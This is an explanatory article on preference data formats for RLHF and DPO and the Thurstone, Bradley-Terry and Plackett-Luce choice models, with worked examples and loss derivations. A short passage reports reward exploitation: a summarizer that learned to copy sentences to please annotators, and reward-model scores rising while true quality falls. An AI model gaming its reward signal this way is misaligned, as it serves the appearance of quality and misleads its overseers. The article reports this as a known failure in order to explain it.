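# Pairwise, listwise and tiered preference data in AI alignment, and the statistical assumptions behind them

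## How preference judgments become a training signal

Preference data are records of which response to a prompt someone judged better than the alternatives. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A model trained only to predict text can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions or keep to the truth. Nobody knows how to write "a good answer" as a formula for a computer to maximize, so developers collect judgments and fit a formula to them. This work is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

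Some tasks don't need preference judgments, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code and assign the reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of over 40,000 human-judged comparisons from NVIDIA, gives the contrasting example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity no rule can verify.

The annotator is whoever supplies the judgment, traditionally a person. A language model that does this job instead is called an LLM judge. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams new to the method skip human data because it is so expensive and laborious to collect, and that the exact balance of human and machine judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

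### One judgment, five records

Suppose there are three candidate responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty". Response A is short and correct. It explains that rivers wash salt out of the rocks, the sun evaporates the water, and the salt stays behind. Response B gives the same explanation, but it is longer and uses the vocabulary of a chemistry textbook. Response C is fluent and cheerful but wrong, because it says the salt comes from fish.

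An annotator's task depends on the labeling interface. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators first assess each response alone, grading its quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained harmful advice. The annotators then ranked all the responses. Suppose our annotator finds A best, B a little worse and C much worse. The dataset can store that opinion in at least five ways.

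| Format | Definition | Record for this prompt | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A judgment of which of two responses is better | A over B | Everything about C, and the size of A's lead |
| Full ranking | An ordering of all the responses, from best to worst | A, then B, then C | That B is close to A and C is not |
| Single-best choice | The selection of one favourite, with the rest left unordered | A, out of A, B and C | That B is better than C |
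| Tiered ranking | An ordering of groups, with no order inside a group | A and B together, then C | A's small lead over B |
| Strength rating | A pairwise comparison with a grade for the size of the difference | A slightly better than B | Everything about C, until the annotator grades more pairs |

All five are relative. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the works behind the present method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. However, a winning response need not be a good one. As Lambert notes, it is only better than the alternatives on the screen. If all three responses had blamed the fish, one of them would still have won.

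Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, observe that current alignment methods still rely predominantly on pairwise comparisons. A pair is easy to judge, but it carries little information. In the example, A is both simpler and shorter than B, and the label "A over B" does not show which difference led to the preference. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a known weakness, because a model given so little information per label may attribute the preference to the wrong feature.

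A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is three for our prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, then trained on the resulting 6 to 36 pairs. Replacing a ranking with some or all of its pairs is called splitting into pairs. Haldar and colleagues object that it discards the structure of the original list. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that ranking a longer list also takes more attention. However, the annotator has to read and understand the prompt only once.

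That saving is why Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses instead of the better of two. An image generator also collects a single-best choice when it shows several pictures and the user picks one. There are also formats in between. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), for example, compares training on the single best response with training on the top two in order.

Tiers and strength ratings record some information about how far apart responses are in quality, but developers often discard it. The InstructGPT labeling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training. Our tiered ranking would therefore have contributed "A over C" and "B over C" but no comparison of A and B. When such a pair is missing, the annotator may have found the two responses equally good or may have been unable to compare them. Kaufmann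 and colleagues report that researchers commonly give equally good responses an even chance of being preferred and delete pairs that the annotator could not compare.

When annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, the training signal also depends on how those ratings are processed. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 for the reverse, with no zero. They collected three to five ratings per pair, averaged the three that agreed best and rounded to the nearest whole number. If three annotators each see a slight difference but split two to one, the average is one third in size and rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues treated such pairs as ties and left them out of reward-model training. A grade also does not represent the same strength of preference everywhere. Ratings for general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" in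 one direction or the other, while ratings for multilingual prompts clustered around zero. A different company had supplied the multilingual annotators, and the prompts may have been easier. Wang and colleagues offer both as possible explanations without choosing between them. Other datasets discard the grades before training. Lambert cites an early Anthropic project that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss.

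### From the record to the trained model

A judgment about three answers on sea salt is of little use in itself, because users will ask other questions. To judge responses no annotator has seen, developers usually train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number, its score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by replacing its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of the responses they beat. The sea salt answers might end up with scores of 1.45 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.80 for C. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score would change no comparison. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of answers that annotators had written themselves.

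The reward model is the middle part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the InstructGPT version, a language model first learned to imitate annotators' own answers to about 13,000 prompts. The reward model was then trained on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, which involved no human judgments, the language model wrote responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The method became well known because annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

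A score predicts what annotators would choose, which can differ from quality, and training can exploit the difference. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize articles, it mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model also makes errors of its own, especially on responses unlike those in its training data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a typical pattern in which the reward model's scores keep rising as training moves the language model further from its starting point, while true quality rises at first and then falls.

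For this reason developers keep the trained model close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before the reinforcement learning stage. They subtract a penalty from each response's score, equal to a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. (The average of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty".) At the value of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for β, a response that has become a thousand times more probable loses 0.14 points, which is small next to A's lead of 0.85 over B. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is reliable. It also preserves variety, since without it the model could settle on one high-scoring answer per prompt. In their experiments on writing style,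 Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge style alone and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. The problem of maximizing the score minus the penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score. The score can therefore be recovered from the probabilities, and it is higher the more probable the trained model makes a response relative to the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relation to train the language model directly on the preference data. Given "A over C", it raises the probability of A and lowers that of C, each relative to the reference model, and it adjusts most strongly when the implied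 scores still rank the pair in the wrong order. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of C, the implied gap between their scores is β times the logarithm of four. DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage but keeps the reference model, and the scores are now implicit in the language model's probabilities.

### Fitting scores to disagreement

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. The annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four responses, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. It is therefore more useful to work with the win probability, the chance that an annotator comparing two responses prefers the first, than to treat "A is better than B" as a fact that a model gets right or wrong.

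Suppose ten annotators compare A with B, and seven prefer A. Let p be A's win probability. If the annotators judge independently, each vote for A has probability p and each vote for B has probability 1 − p, so this sequence of votes has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. That is 0.00098 for p = 0.5, 0.00222 for p = 0.7 and 0.00048 for p = 0.9. The maximum is at p = 0.7, which is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data would have been most probable.

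Reward models and DPO apply the same principle to scores. Ouyang and colleagues treated the difference between two scores as the log-odds of winning. Odds of seven to three therefore correspond to a gap of 0.85, the same gap as between A and B above.

*ResponseRank* (2025) points out, however, that in many practical settings each comparison has a single outcome, not ten votes. One vote for A is most probable when p equals 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap in log-odds. Real scores stay finite for two reasons. The same network has to score every response in the dataset, so what it learns from this pair must also fit thousands of others. Developers also stop training early. Ouyang and colleagues went through their data only once, because further passes made the reward model memorize it.

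### The rule between scores and choices

Converting votes to scores requires a rule, and the log-odds rule is only one option. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and nobody has compared A with C. Under the log-odds rule, the odds multiply (7:3 × 4:1 = 28:3), so A should beat C about 90% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues also list a linear rule, common in theoretical work, under which the win probability rises linearly with the score gap until it reaches 100%. Under that rule, the same data imply that A beats C every time.

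Every training objective contains a rule of this kind, whatever the format of the data. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalizes the idea by treating any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who approximately maximizes a hidden reward. The set has two options for a pairwise comparison and six for a full ranking of our three responses, one for each possible order. DPO uses the same rule as the reward model it replaces.

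The rules in common use assume that each response has a single score, so a response that beats B and loses to C falls between them on one scale. For lists, they also assume that the odds of preferring A to B stay the same whether or not C is shown. They treat disagreement between annotators as random noise around a shared opinion. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the first assumption, that one reward determines human preference, a strong one. Raheja and Pochhi count the choice of preference model among the three basic decisions in designing a training method, although it often seems to be made by default. Kaufmann and colleagues say one compelling reason for the popularity of the log-odds family is that its formulas are easy to compute with, but this isn't evidence that annotators behave as the formulas assume.

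The central problem in choosing a format and an objective is whether annotators' choices follow the assumed rule. Maximum likelihood gives every response a score even when they don't, and a language model can be trained on those scores just as easily. To find out, we have to test the judgments themselves and, when a test fails, work out what the scores mean.

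## What the Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume

The log-odds rule belongs to a family of choice models that psychologists and statisticians developed decades before language models. All of them can be written as random utility models, in which each response has a fixed score plus random noise and the annotator chooses the response with the highest total. If s(A) is A's score and ε(A) is its noise on one occasion, the annotator prefers A to B when s(A) + ε(A) > s(B) + ε(B).

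This construction alone allows a very wide range of behaviour. Further assumptions about the noise narrow that range. They concern the shape of its distribution, its size for each response, and whether the noise on different responses is related.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions gives different answers. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, which is the specimen's place on the scale, and defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The difference between two such impressions is then normal too, which gives the win probability:

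P(A over B) = Φ( [s(A) − s(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r·σ(A)·σ(B)] )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, σ(A) and σ(B) are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The correlation can be positive, for example when an observer in a generous mood overrates both specimens, or negative, when an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse.

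If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than win probabilities to fit them to. Even with one correlation for the whole series, Thurstone needed at least five specimens, which supply ten win probabilities for nine unknowns. He therefore set out five cases, most of which simplify the formula further. In Case V, the simplest, the impressions are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation σ, so only the gap between the scores matters:

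P(A over B) = Φ( [s(A) − s(B)] / (σ√2) )

From here on, "the Thurstone model" means Case V. Its assumption of zero correlation can be relaxed to an equal correlation between all pairs. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that such a correlation changes only the unit of measurement, because a mood that raises every impression equally cancels out of every comparison.

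Equal noise is a more serious restriction, and Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a hypothetical example of three handwriting specimens. Judges agree closely about the quality of the first, less about the second and least about the third. They prefer the second to the first, and the third to the second, 71% of the time in each case. Yet the gap in average quality between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second. Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for lifted weights, which all look alike, but an unlikely one for specimens of English composition. Chatbot answers are much more like compositions than weights. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for deciding from the data whether to allow unequal noise.

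### The Bradley-Terry formula

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s as a way to rate players in tournaments. Each response has a positive weight w, and its chance of winning is its share of the two weights:

P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

If the score is the logarithm of the weight, this is the log-odds rule that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

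Suppose the three answers about sea salt, A, B and C, have Bradley-Terry weights of 9, 3 and 1. A then beats B in 9/12 of comparisons and B beats C in 3/4, both 75%, and A must beat C in 9/10, or 90%. Under the Thurstone model, a 75% win probability corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations of the difference. The gap between A and C is twice that, 1.349, so A should beat C about 91% of the time.

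Yellott recounts that the psychologist Duncan Luce had already tabulated the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry predictions for pairs and found them almost identical. Telling a 90% win rate from a 91% one would take thousands of votes. The predictions differ more when wins are lopsided. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry, but only about once in 190 under Thurstone. An occasional upset therefore changes Bradley-Terry scores less than Thurstone scores.

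The requirement on A and C follows from the product rule, which multiplies the odds as in the earlier example (here 3 × 3 = 9). *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) interprets the rule in terms of cycles. Suppose someone compares each of the three pairs once, with fresh noise each time. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, is 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25, also 5.6%. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions are always equally likely.

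So annotators who fit the model perfectly will still produce a cycle here in 11% of cases. A cycle among single votes is therefore not evidence against the model, but a persistent excess of cycles in one direction would be. Testing the model requires at least three responses, because with only two, some gap in scores can reproduce any win probability strictly between 0 and 100%.

### How much transitivity pairs impose

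Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. When choices are random, there are several ways to extend this definition to win probabilities. In an example from He and Natenzon, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 60%, the smaller of the two rates |
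| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80%, the larger of the two rates |
| Bradley-Terry model | 85.7% exactly |
| Thurstone model | 86.3% exactly |

(He and Natenzon define the strong condition slightly more strictly, so that here A would have to beat C more than 80% of the time. No finite set of votes could distinguish the two versions.)

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the noise is independent and identically distributed, whatever the shape of its distribution. The win probability then depends only on the score gap and increases with it. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. A therefore beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

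The argument fails if the noise differs between responses. In another of Thurstone's handwriting examples, two specimens have the same average quality, but judges agree about one and disagree widely about the other. Against a poorer specimen that judges also agree about, the first wins perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and the disputed one only 70 or 80%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the disputed specimen to beat the poorer one at least as often as the first does, because the disputed specimen and the first each win half of their comparisons with each other.

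Similarity between responses can also break the rule. Suppose A′ is answer A with one spelling mistake corrected, and 95% of annotators prefer A′ to A. Suppose also that they split evenly between A and B, which differ in length and tone. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A′ to beat B at least 95% of the time, even though the correction doesn't change the differences in length and tone. He and Natenzon trace this kind of example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. They also report the same pattern in a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, in which people picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. People correctly picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape.

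Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds in all these examples. He and Natenzon prove that it holds exactly when the win probability is an increasing function of the score gap divided by a distance between the two responses. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third response is never shorter than the direct route. Thurstone's full formula has this form because the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions is such a distance, provided no two impressions are perfectly correlated. Normal noise with unequal variances or correlations therefore guarantees moderate but not strong stochastic transitivity.

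A random utility model need not satisfy any of the three forms of stochastic transitivity. In the standard counterexample, given by He and Natenzon, one third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Every annotator's ranking is consistent, which is why Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, warn that violations of weak stochastic transitivity do not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive.

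The noise in that example is strongly dependent across responses, but independent noise does not guarantee transitivity either. Let the total for A be 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, the total for B be 1, 6 or 8, and the total for C be 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. Each total averages 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Some recent papers wrongly attribute strong stochastic transitivity to all random utility models. It holds for the usual ones because their noise is independent and identically distributed.

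### From pairs to lists

Pairwise probabilities alone don't determine how an annotator chooses among three responses. Luce's choice axiom, from his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to lists. The chance of choosing a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the list. If responses A, B and C have weights 9, 3 and 1, an annotator asked for the single best response picks A with probability 9/13 (69%), B with probability 3/13 (23%) and C with probability 1/13 (8%).

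The odds of choosing A over B are 9 to 3 whatever else is in the list. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The best-known objection is that it fails when the list contains near-copies, such as a red bus and a blue bus. A dataset of pairs can't be used to test IIA, because A and B never appear together with other options.

In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett applied the same idea to full rankings. The annotator chooses the best response from the list, removes it, chooses the best of what remains, and so on to the end:

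P(A, B, C) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C)] × w(B) / [w(B) + w(C)]

This is the Plackett-Luce model. For weights 9, 3 and 1 it assigns the following probabilities to the six possible rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9/13 × 3/4 = 27/52 | 51.9% |
| A, C, B | 9/13 × 1/4 = 9/52 | 17.3% |
| B, A, C | 3/13 × 9/10 = 27/130 | 20.8% |
| B, C, A | 3/13 × 1/10 = 3/130 | 2.3% |
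| C, A, B | 1/13 × 9/12 = 3/52 | 5.8% |
| C, B, A | 1/13 × 3/12 = 1/52 | 1.9% |

The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B again add up to 75%, and the other two pairs also keep their Bradley-Terry win probabilities. The formula also assumes that once A is ranked first, B beats C with probability 3/4, the same as if A had not been an option. An annotator violates this assumption if reading a very clear answer first makes them judge the other two more harshly for their jargon.

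### Gumbel noise and the softmax

Plackett-Luce is also a random utility model, although it is stated as a procedure for choosing, without scores or noise. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, a limiting distribution for the largest of many random values, which Yellott calls the double exponential. Yellott credits this result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley and proves it in a few lines, with an argument that amounts to a race between clocks.

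Suppose each response has a clock that rings at random, A's nine times a minute on average, B's three times and C's once. A's clock first rings at t minutes with probability density 9e^(−9t), and B's and C's clocks are still silent then with probabilities e^(−3t) and e^(−t). Multiplying the three terms gives 9e^(−13t), the density for A's clock ringing before the others at time t. Adding this up over all times gives 9/13, the probability that Luce's formula assigns to A.

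To turn the race into scores and noise, write A's waiting time as Y/w(A), where Y is the random waiting time of a clock that rings once a minute. The shortest wait belongs to the response with the largest value of log w(A) − log Y. The first term is A's score and the second, −log Y, is the noise. The chance that this noise is below x is exp(−e^(−x)), which defines the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the highest total of score and Gumbel noise therefore selects A with probability

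P(A) = e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C)]

This formula is the softmax, which language models also use to turn their outputs into next-word probabilities. The race also yields Plackett's ranking formula. The time a clock has already run doesn't affect the probability distribution of its remaining time, so after A rings, the race between B and C starts afresh.

The clocks also let us interpret the model using the statistics of survival times. As long as neither clock has rung, A's is three times as likely as B's to ring in the next instant. Statisticians call the rate at which a clock rings, given that it has not yet rung, its hazard. The fixed ratio between hazards is the proportional-hazards assumption of David Cox's 1972 model, which medical researchers use to compare patients' survival. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the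 Plackett-Luce formula is identical to the one used to fit Cox's model. Nagpal states the assumption in terms of utilities, but Cox's formula takes items in order from the smallest value up. For a ranking from the best down, the waiting times therefore have proportional hazards, rather than the utilities, and the best response arrives first.

The cumulative distributions of the values annotators assign to two responses therefore cannot cross. Suppose half the annotators find a joke brilliant and half find it offensive, while everyone finds a second joke passable. The first joke is more likely than the second to receive a very high value and also more likely to receive a very low one, which no pair of Plackett-Luce weights can represent. Nagpal expects this limitation to cause errors in estimating preferences on polarizing subjects, but does not measure them. The Thurstone model has the same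 limitation because its distributions all have the same shape and differ only in position.

### What pairs cannot reveal about the noise

Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs and Luce's formula for lists. Yellott asked whether any other independent and identically distributed noise would do the same. Other distributions also work for pairs, because a pairwise comparison depends only on the difference between two noise terms, and Bradley-Terry only requires that difference to follow the logistic distribution. The difference between two Gumbel variables is logistic. It stays logistic if both variables are flipped left to right, because this only reverses the sign of the difference, and the logistic distribution is symmetric around zero. There are also stranger solutions, including one whose formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to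 base a theory of choice on that one.

Choices among three responses remove this ambiguity. The table shows three kinds of noise, each with scores set so that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time.

| Noise | A beats C | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three | Odds of A to B from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Plackett-Luce) | 90.0% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 3.00 |
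| Normal (Thurstone) | 91.1% | 71.5% | 23.2% | 5.3% | 3.08 |
| Flipped Gumbel | 90.0% | 72.7% | 23.1% | 4.2% | 3.15 |

Flipped Gumbel noise matches Bradley-Terry on every pair but violates IIA, because adding C to the list raises the odds of A over B from 3 to 3.15. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for pairs and triples at all possible scores. A developer therefore assumes IIA when applying a softmax to a list of three or more items, but not when training on pairs with the log-odds rule.

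The theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent. Yellott shows that if they may be correlated, no choice experiment can identify their distribution, so annotators who obey IIA need not have Gumbel noise. When the noise is independent, choices among three responses are enough to identify most familiar distributions, but not every distribution. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* (Rockwell and Yellott, 1979) proves that for any list length n, there are two different noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities for n responses but different ones for n + 1. The normal distribution is unusual because choices between pairs are enough to identify it.

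Yellott also gives a reason to assume Gumbel noise. If someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from a tray with ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of ending up with coffee should be the same both times. With independent, identically distributed noise, this holds only if the noise is Gumbel. The largest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by the same amount for all three drinks. The largest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw, so the favourite drink would be chosen more often from the tray. Requiring the chances to stay the same is a weaker condition than IIA, because it concerns only lists in which every option is duplicated the same number of times.

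### Ranking from the worst up

An annotator can also build a ranking by finding the worst response, setting it aside, and finding the worst of the rest. Plackett-Luce does not give the same result for this procedure as for repeatedly choosing the best response.

The worst-up version replaces the weights with their reciprocals, 1/9, 1/3 and 1, so the weakest response is the most likely to be picked first. The win probabilities for pairs stay the same, as do the probabilities of the rankings A, B, C (27/52) and C, B, A (1/52). The probabilities of the other four rankings change. A, C, B rises from 17.3% to 20.8% while B, A, C falls from 20.8% to 17.3%, and B, C, A rises from 2.3% to 5.8% while C, A, B falls from 5.8% to 2.3%.

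*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) explains the discrepancy by the shape of the noise. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail towards high values, so a model that builds the ranking from the best down puts a weak response first more often than it puts a strong one last. C comes first 7.7% of the time, while A comes last only 4.2% of the time. Building the ranking from the worst up is equivalent to flipping the noise, which swaps the two figures. Normal noise is symmetric, so a Thurstone model gives the same ranking probabilities in both directions.

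Henry Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that every response must be equally likely to win if three conditions hold: rankings come from a random utility model, annotators can build them by independent successive choices either from best to worst or from worst to best, and the same ranking is equally probable in both directions. Yellott found by computer search that for three responses the probabilities in the two directions never differ by more than 0.05, and he considered this difference practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That is probably right for a laboratory study, and alignment datasets seldom contain enough rankings of the same responses to detect it either. The direction is still a modelling choice, because a stored ranking does not record whether the annotator began by picking the best response or by eliminating the worst.

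### The least data that could contradict each assumption

Data in a given format can test an assumption only if they could contradict it. In the last column below, we assume there are enough votes to estimate each probability well.

| Assumption | Formula | Least data that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response, with identically distributed noise | P(A over B) = F[s(A) − s(B)], with F increasing | Pairs among three responses |
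| Stochastic transitivity | If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is at least 1/2 (weak), above the smaller rate or equal to both (moderate), or at least the larger rate (strong) | Pairs among three responses |
| Product rule | Odds(A:C) = odds(A:B) × odds(B:C) | Pairs among three responses |
| Independent noise | ε(A) is unrelated to ε(B) | Pairs among three responses, if some are more closely correlated than others |
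| IIA | P(A from list) / P(B from list) = w(A) / w(B) for every list | Single-best choices from three responses, set against choices from pairs |
| Repeated choice | P(A, B, C) = P(A from all three) × P(B over C) | Full rankings of three responses |
| Equal noise for every annotator | The same σ throughout | Pairs among three responses, judged repeatedly by two annotators |

The table omits the assumption that noise is equal for every prompt because comparisons within a prompt cannot test it. They determine only the ratio of the score gap to the noise, so a gap of 1.1 with ordinary noise and a gap of 2.2 with twice the noise both produce 75% wins. The assumption still affects later training, when a single penalty coefficient β applies to all prompts. If annotators were twice as noisy on one prompt, its fitted scores would be half as far apart, and the same penalty would keep the model closer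 to its starting point on that prompt.

Pooled votes from annotators with different noise levels can depart from Bradley-Terry even when the annotators share the same scores and each fits the model exactly. Suppose one annotator follows the 9-3-1 weights and another has the same scores but twice the noise. The noisier annotator prefers A to B 63% of the time, B to C 63% and A to C 75%. If each supplies half the votes, the pooled rates are 69%, 69% and 82.5%. The product rule would require 83.5% for A over C, so the discrepancy is small.

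Pooling annotators who want different things can do much more damage. Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, so the noise is that person's own inconsistency. Applying it to a group whose members each judge a pair once required a further assumption, which Thurstone considered safe provided that the group "is not split in some curious way". The three groups with rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B are split in such a way, and no set of scores can reproduce their votes.

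## Turning a ranked list into a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts a training example, and training adjusts the model to reduce this number. In maximum likelihood, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking is a series of choices, so its loss is a sum with one term per choice.

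### The loss for a reward model

If s is the reward model's score, the loss for the ranking A, B, C of the three sea salt answers is

Loss = −log( e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C)] ) − log( e^s(B) / [e^s(B) + e^s(C)] )

For a list of K responses, numbered from best to worst, it is

Loss = Σ (i = 1 to K − 1) of { log[e^s(i) + e^s(i+1) + … + e^s(K)] − s(i) }

The last response has no term of its own because it is the only one left to choose. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

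Suppose the scores of A, B and C are the logarithms of the weights 9, 3 and 1. For the ranking A, B, C, the first choice adds −log(9/13), or 0.37, to the loss and the second adds −log(3/4), or 0.29, for a total of 0.66. The reverse ranking, C, B, A, would give a loss of 3.95.

As with pairs, adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing, because the factor e^c cancels in each fraction.

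### Listwise DPO

DPO can use the same loss because of this cancellation. The formula that Rafailov and colleagues use to recover the score r(y) of a response y from its probabilities is

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Here π(y) is the response's probability under the trained model and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Z is the normalizing constant that makes the trained model's probabilities add up to one. Computing Z is impractical because it would require summing over every possible response to the prompt.

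Fortunately, Z depends only on the prompt. Write R(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). If we substitute the expression for r(y) into the first choice, each exponential becomes R(y)^β times Z^β:

P(A first) = R(A)^β · Z^β / ( [R(A)^β + R(B)^β + R(C)^β] · Z^β )

The factor Z^β cancels. At the second choice A is gone, but B and C are still responses to the same prompt, so they have the same factor and it cancels again. The same happens at each later choice in the list. The factor would fail to cancel only if the list mixed responses to different prompts.

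This leaves the Plackett-Luce loss with R(y)^β as the weight of each response. Rafailov and colleagues included this version in the original DPO paper, but *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) notes that they reported no experiments with it.

The exponent β makes the required changes in a response's probability enormous, but the change per token is modest. If fitting the rankings requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C and β is 0.05, the value in the LiPO experiments, R(A) must be 9²⁰ times R(C), or about 10¹⁹ times. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so small changes to each token multiply. If both answers are 200 tokens long, raising the probability of each token in A by about 12% and lowering that of each token in C by about 10% is enough.

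### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each adjustment. At every choice, training raises the chosen response's score in proportion to how far its predicted probability fell short of 100%, and lowers the score of each other available response in proportion to its predicted probability. If the model gave A 10%, B 10% and C 80%, and the annotator chose A, then A's score rises by 0.9 units, B's falls by 0.1, and C's falls by 0.8 because the model had wrongly favoured it.

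Listwise DPO applies the same pushes, multiplied by β, to the log-probabilities of the responses. The trained model normally starts out equal to the reference model, so all scores begin at zero. The table shows the first push from the ranking A, B, C under several losses, where each pairwise loss is a plain sum over the pairs it uses.

| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
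| Full ranking | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Single best | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| All pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Adjacent pairs (A over B, B over C) | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Best and worst (A over C) | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The three pairwise losses initially update the model in the same direction. The updates diverge once the predicted probabilities have moved away from one half, and the losses can converge to very different solutions.

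### Keeping only the top of the list

An annotator may rank only the best k responses and leave the rest unordered. The loss then keeps only its first k terms. The unranked responses still affect the loss because they stay in the denominators, as options the annotator passed over.

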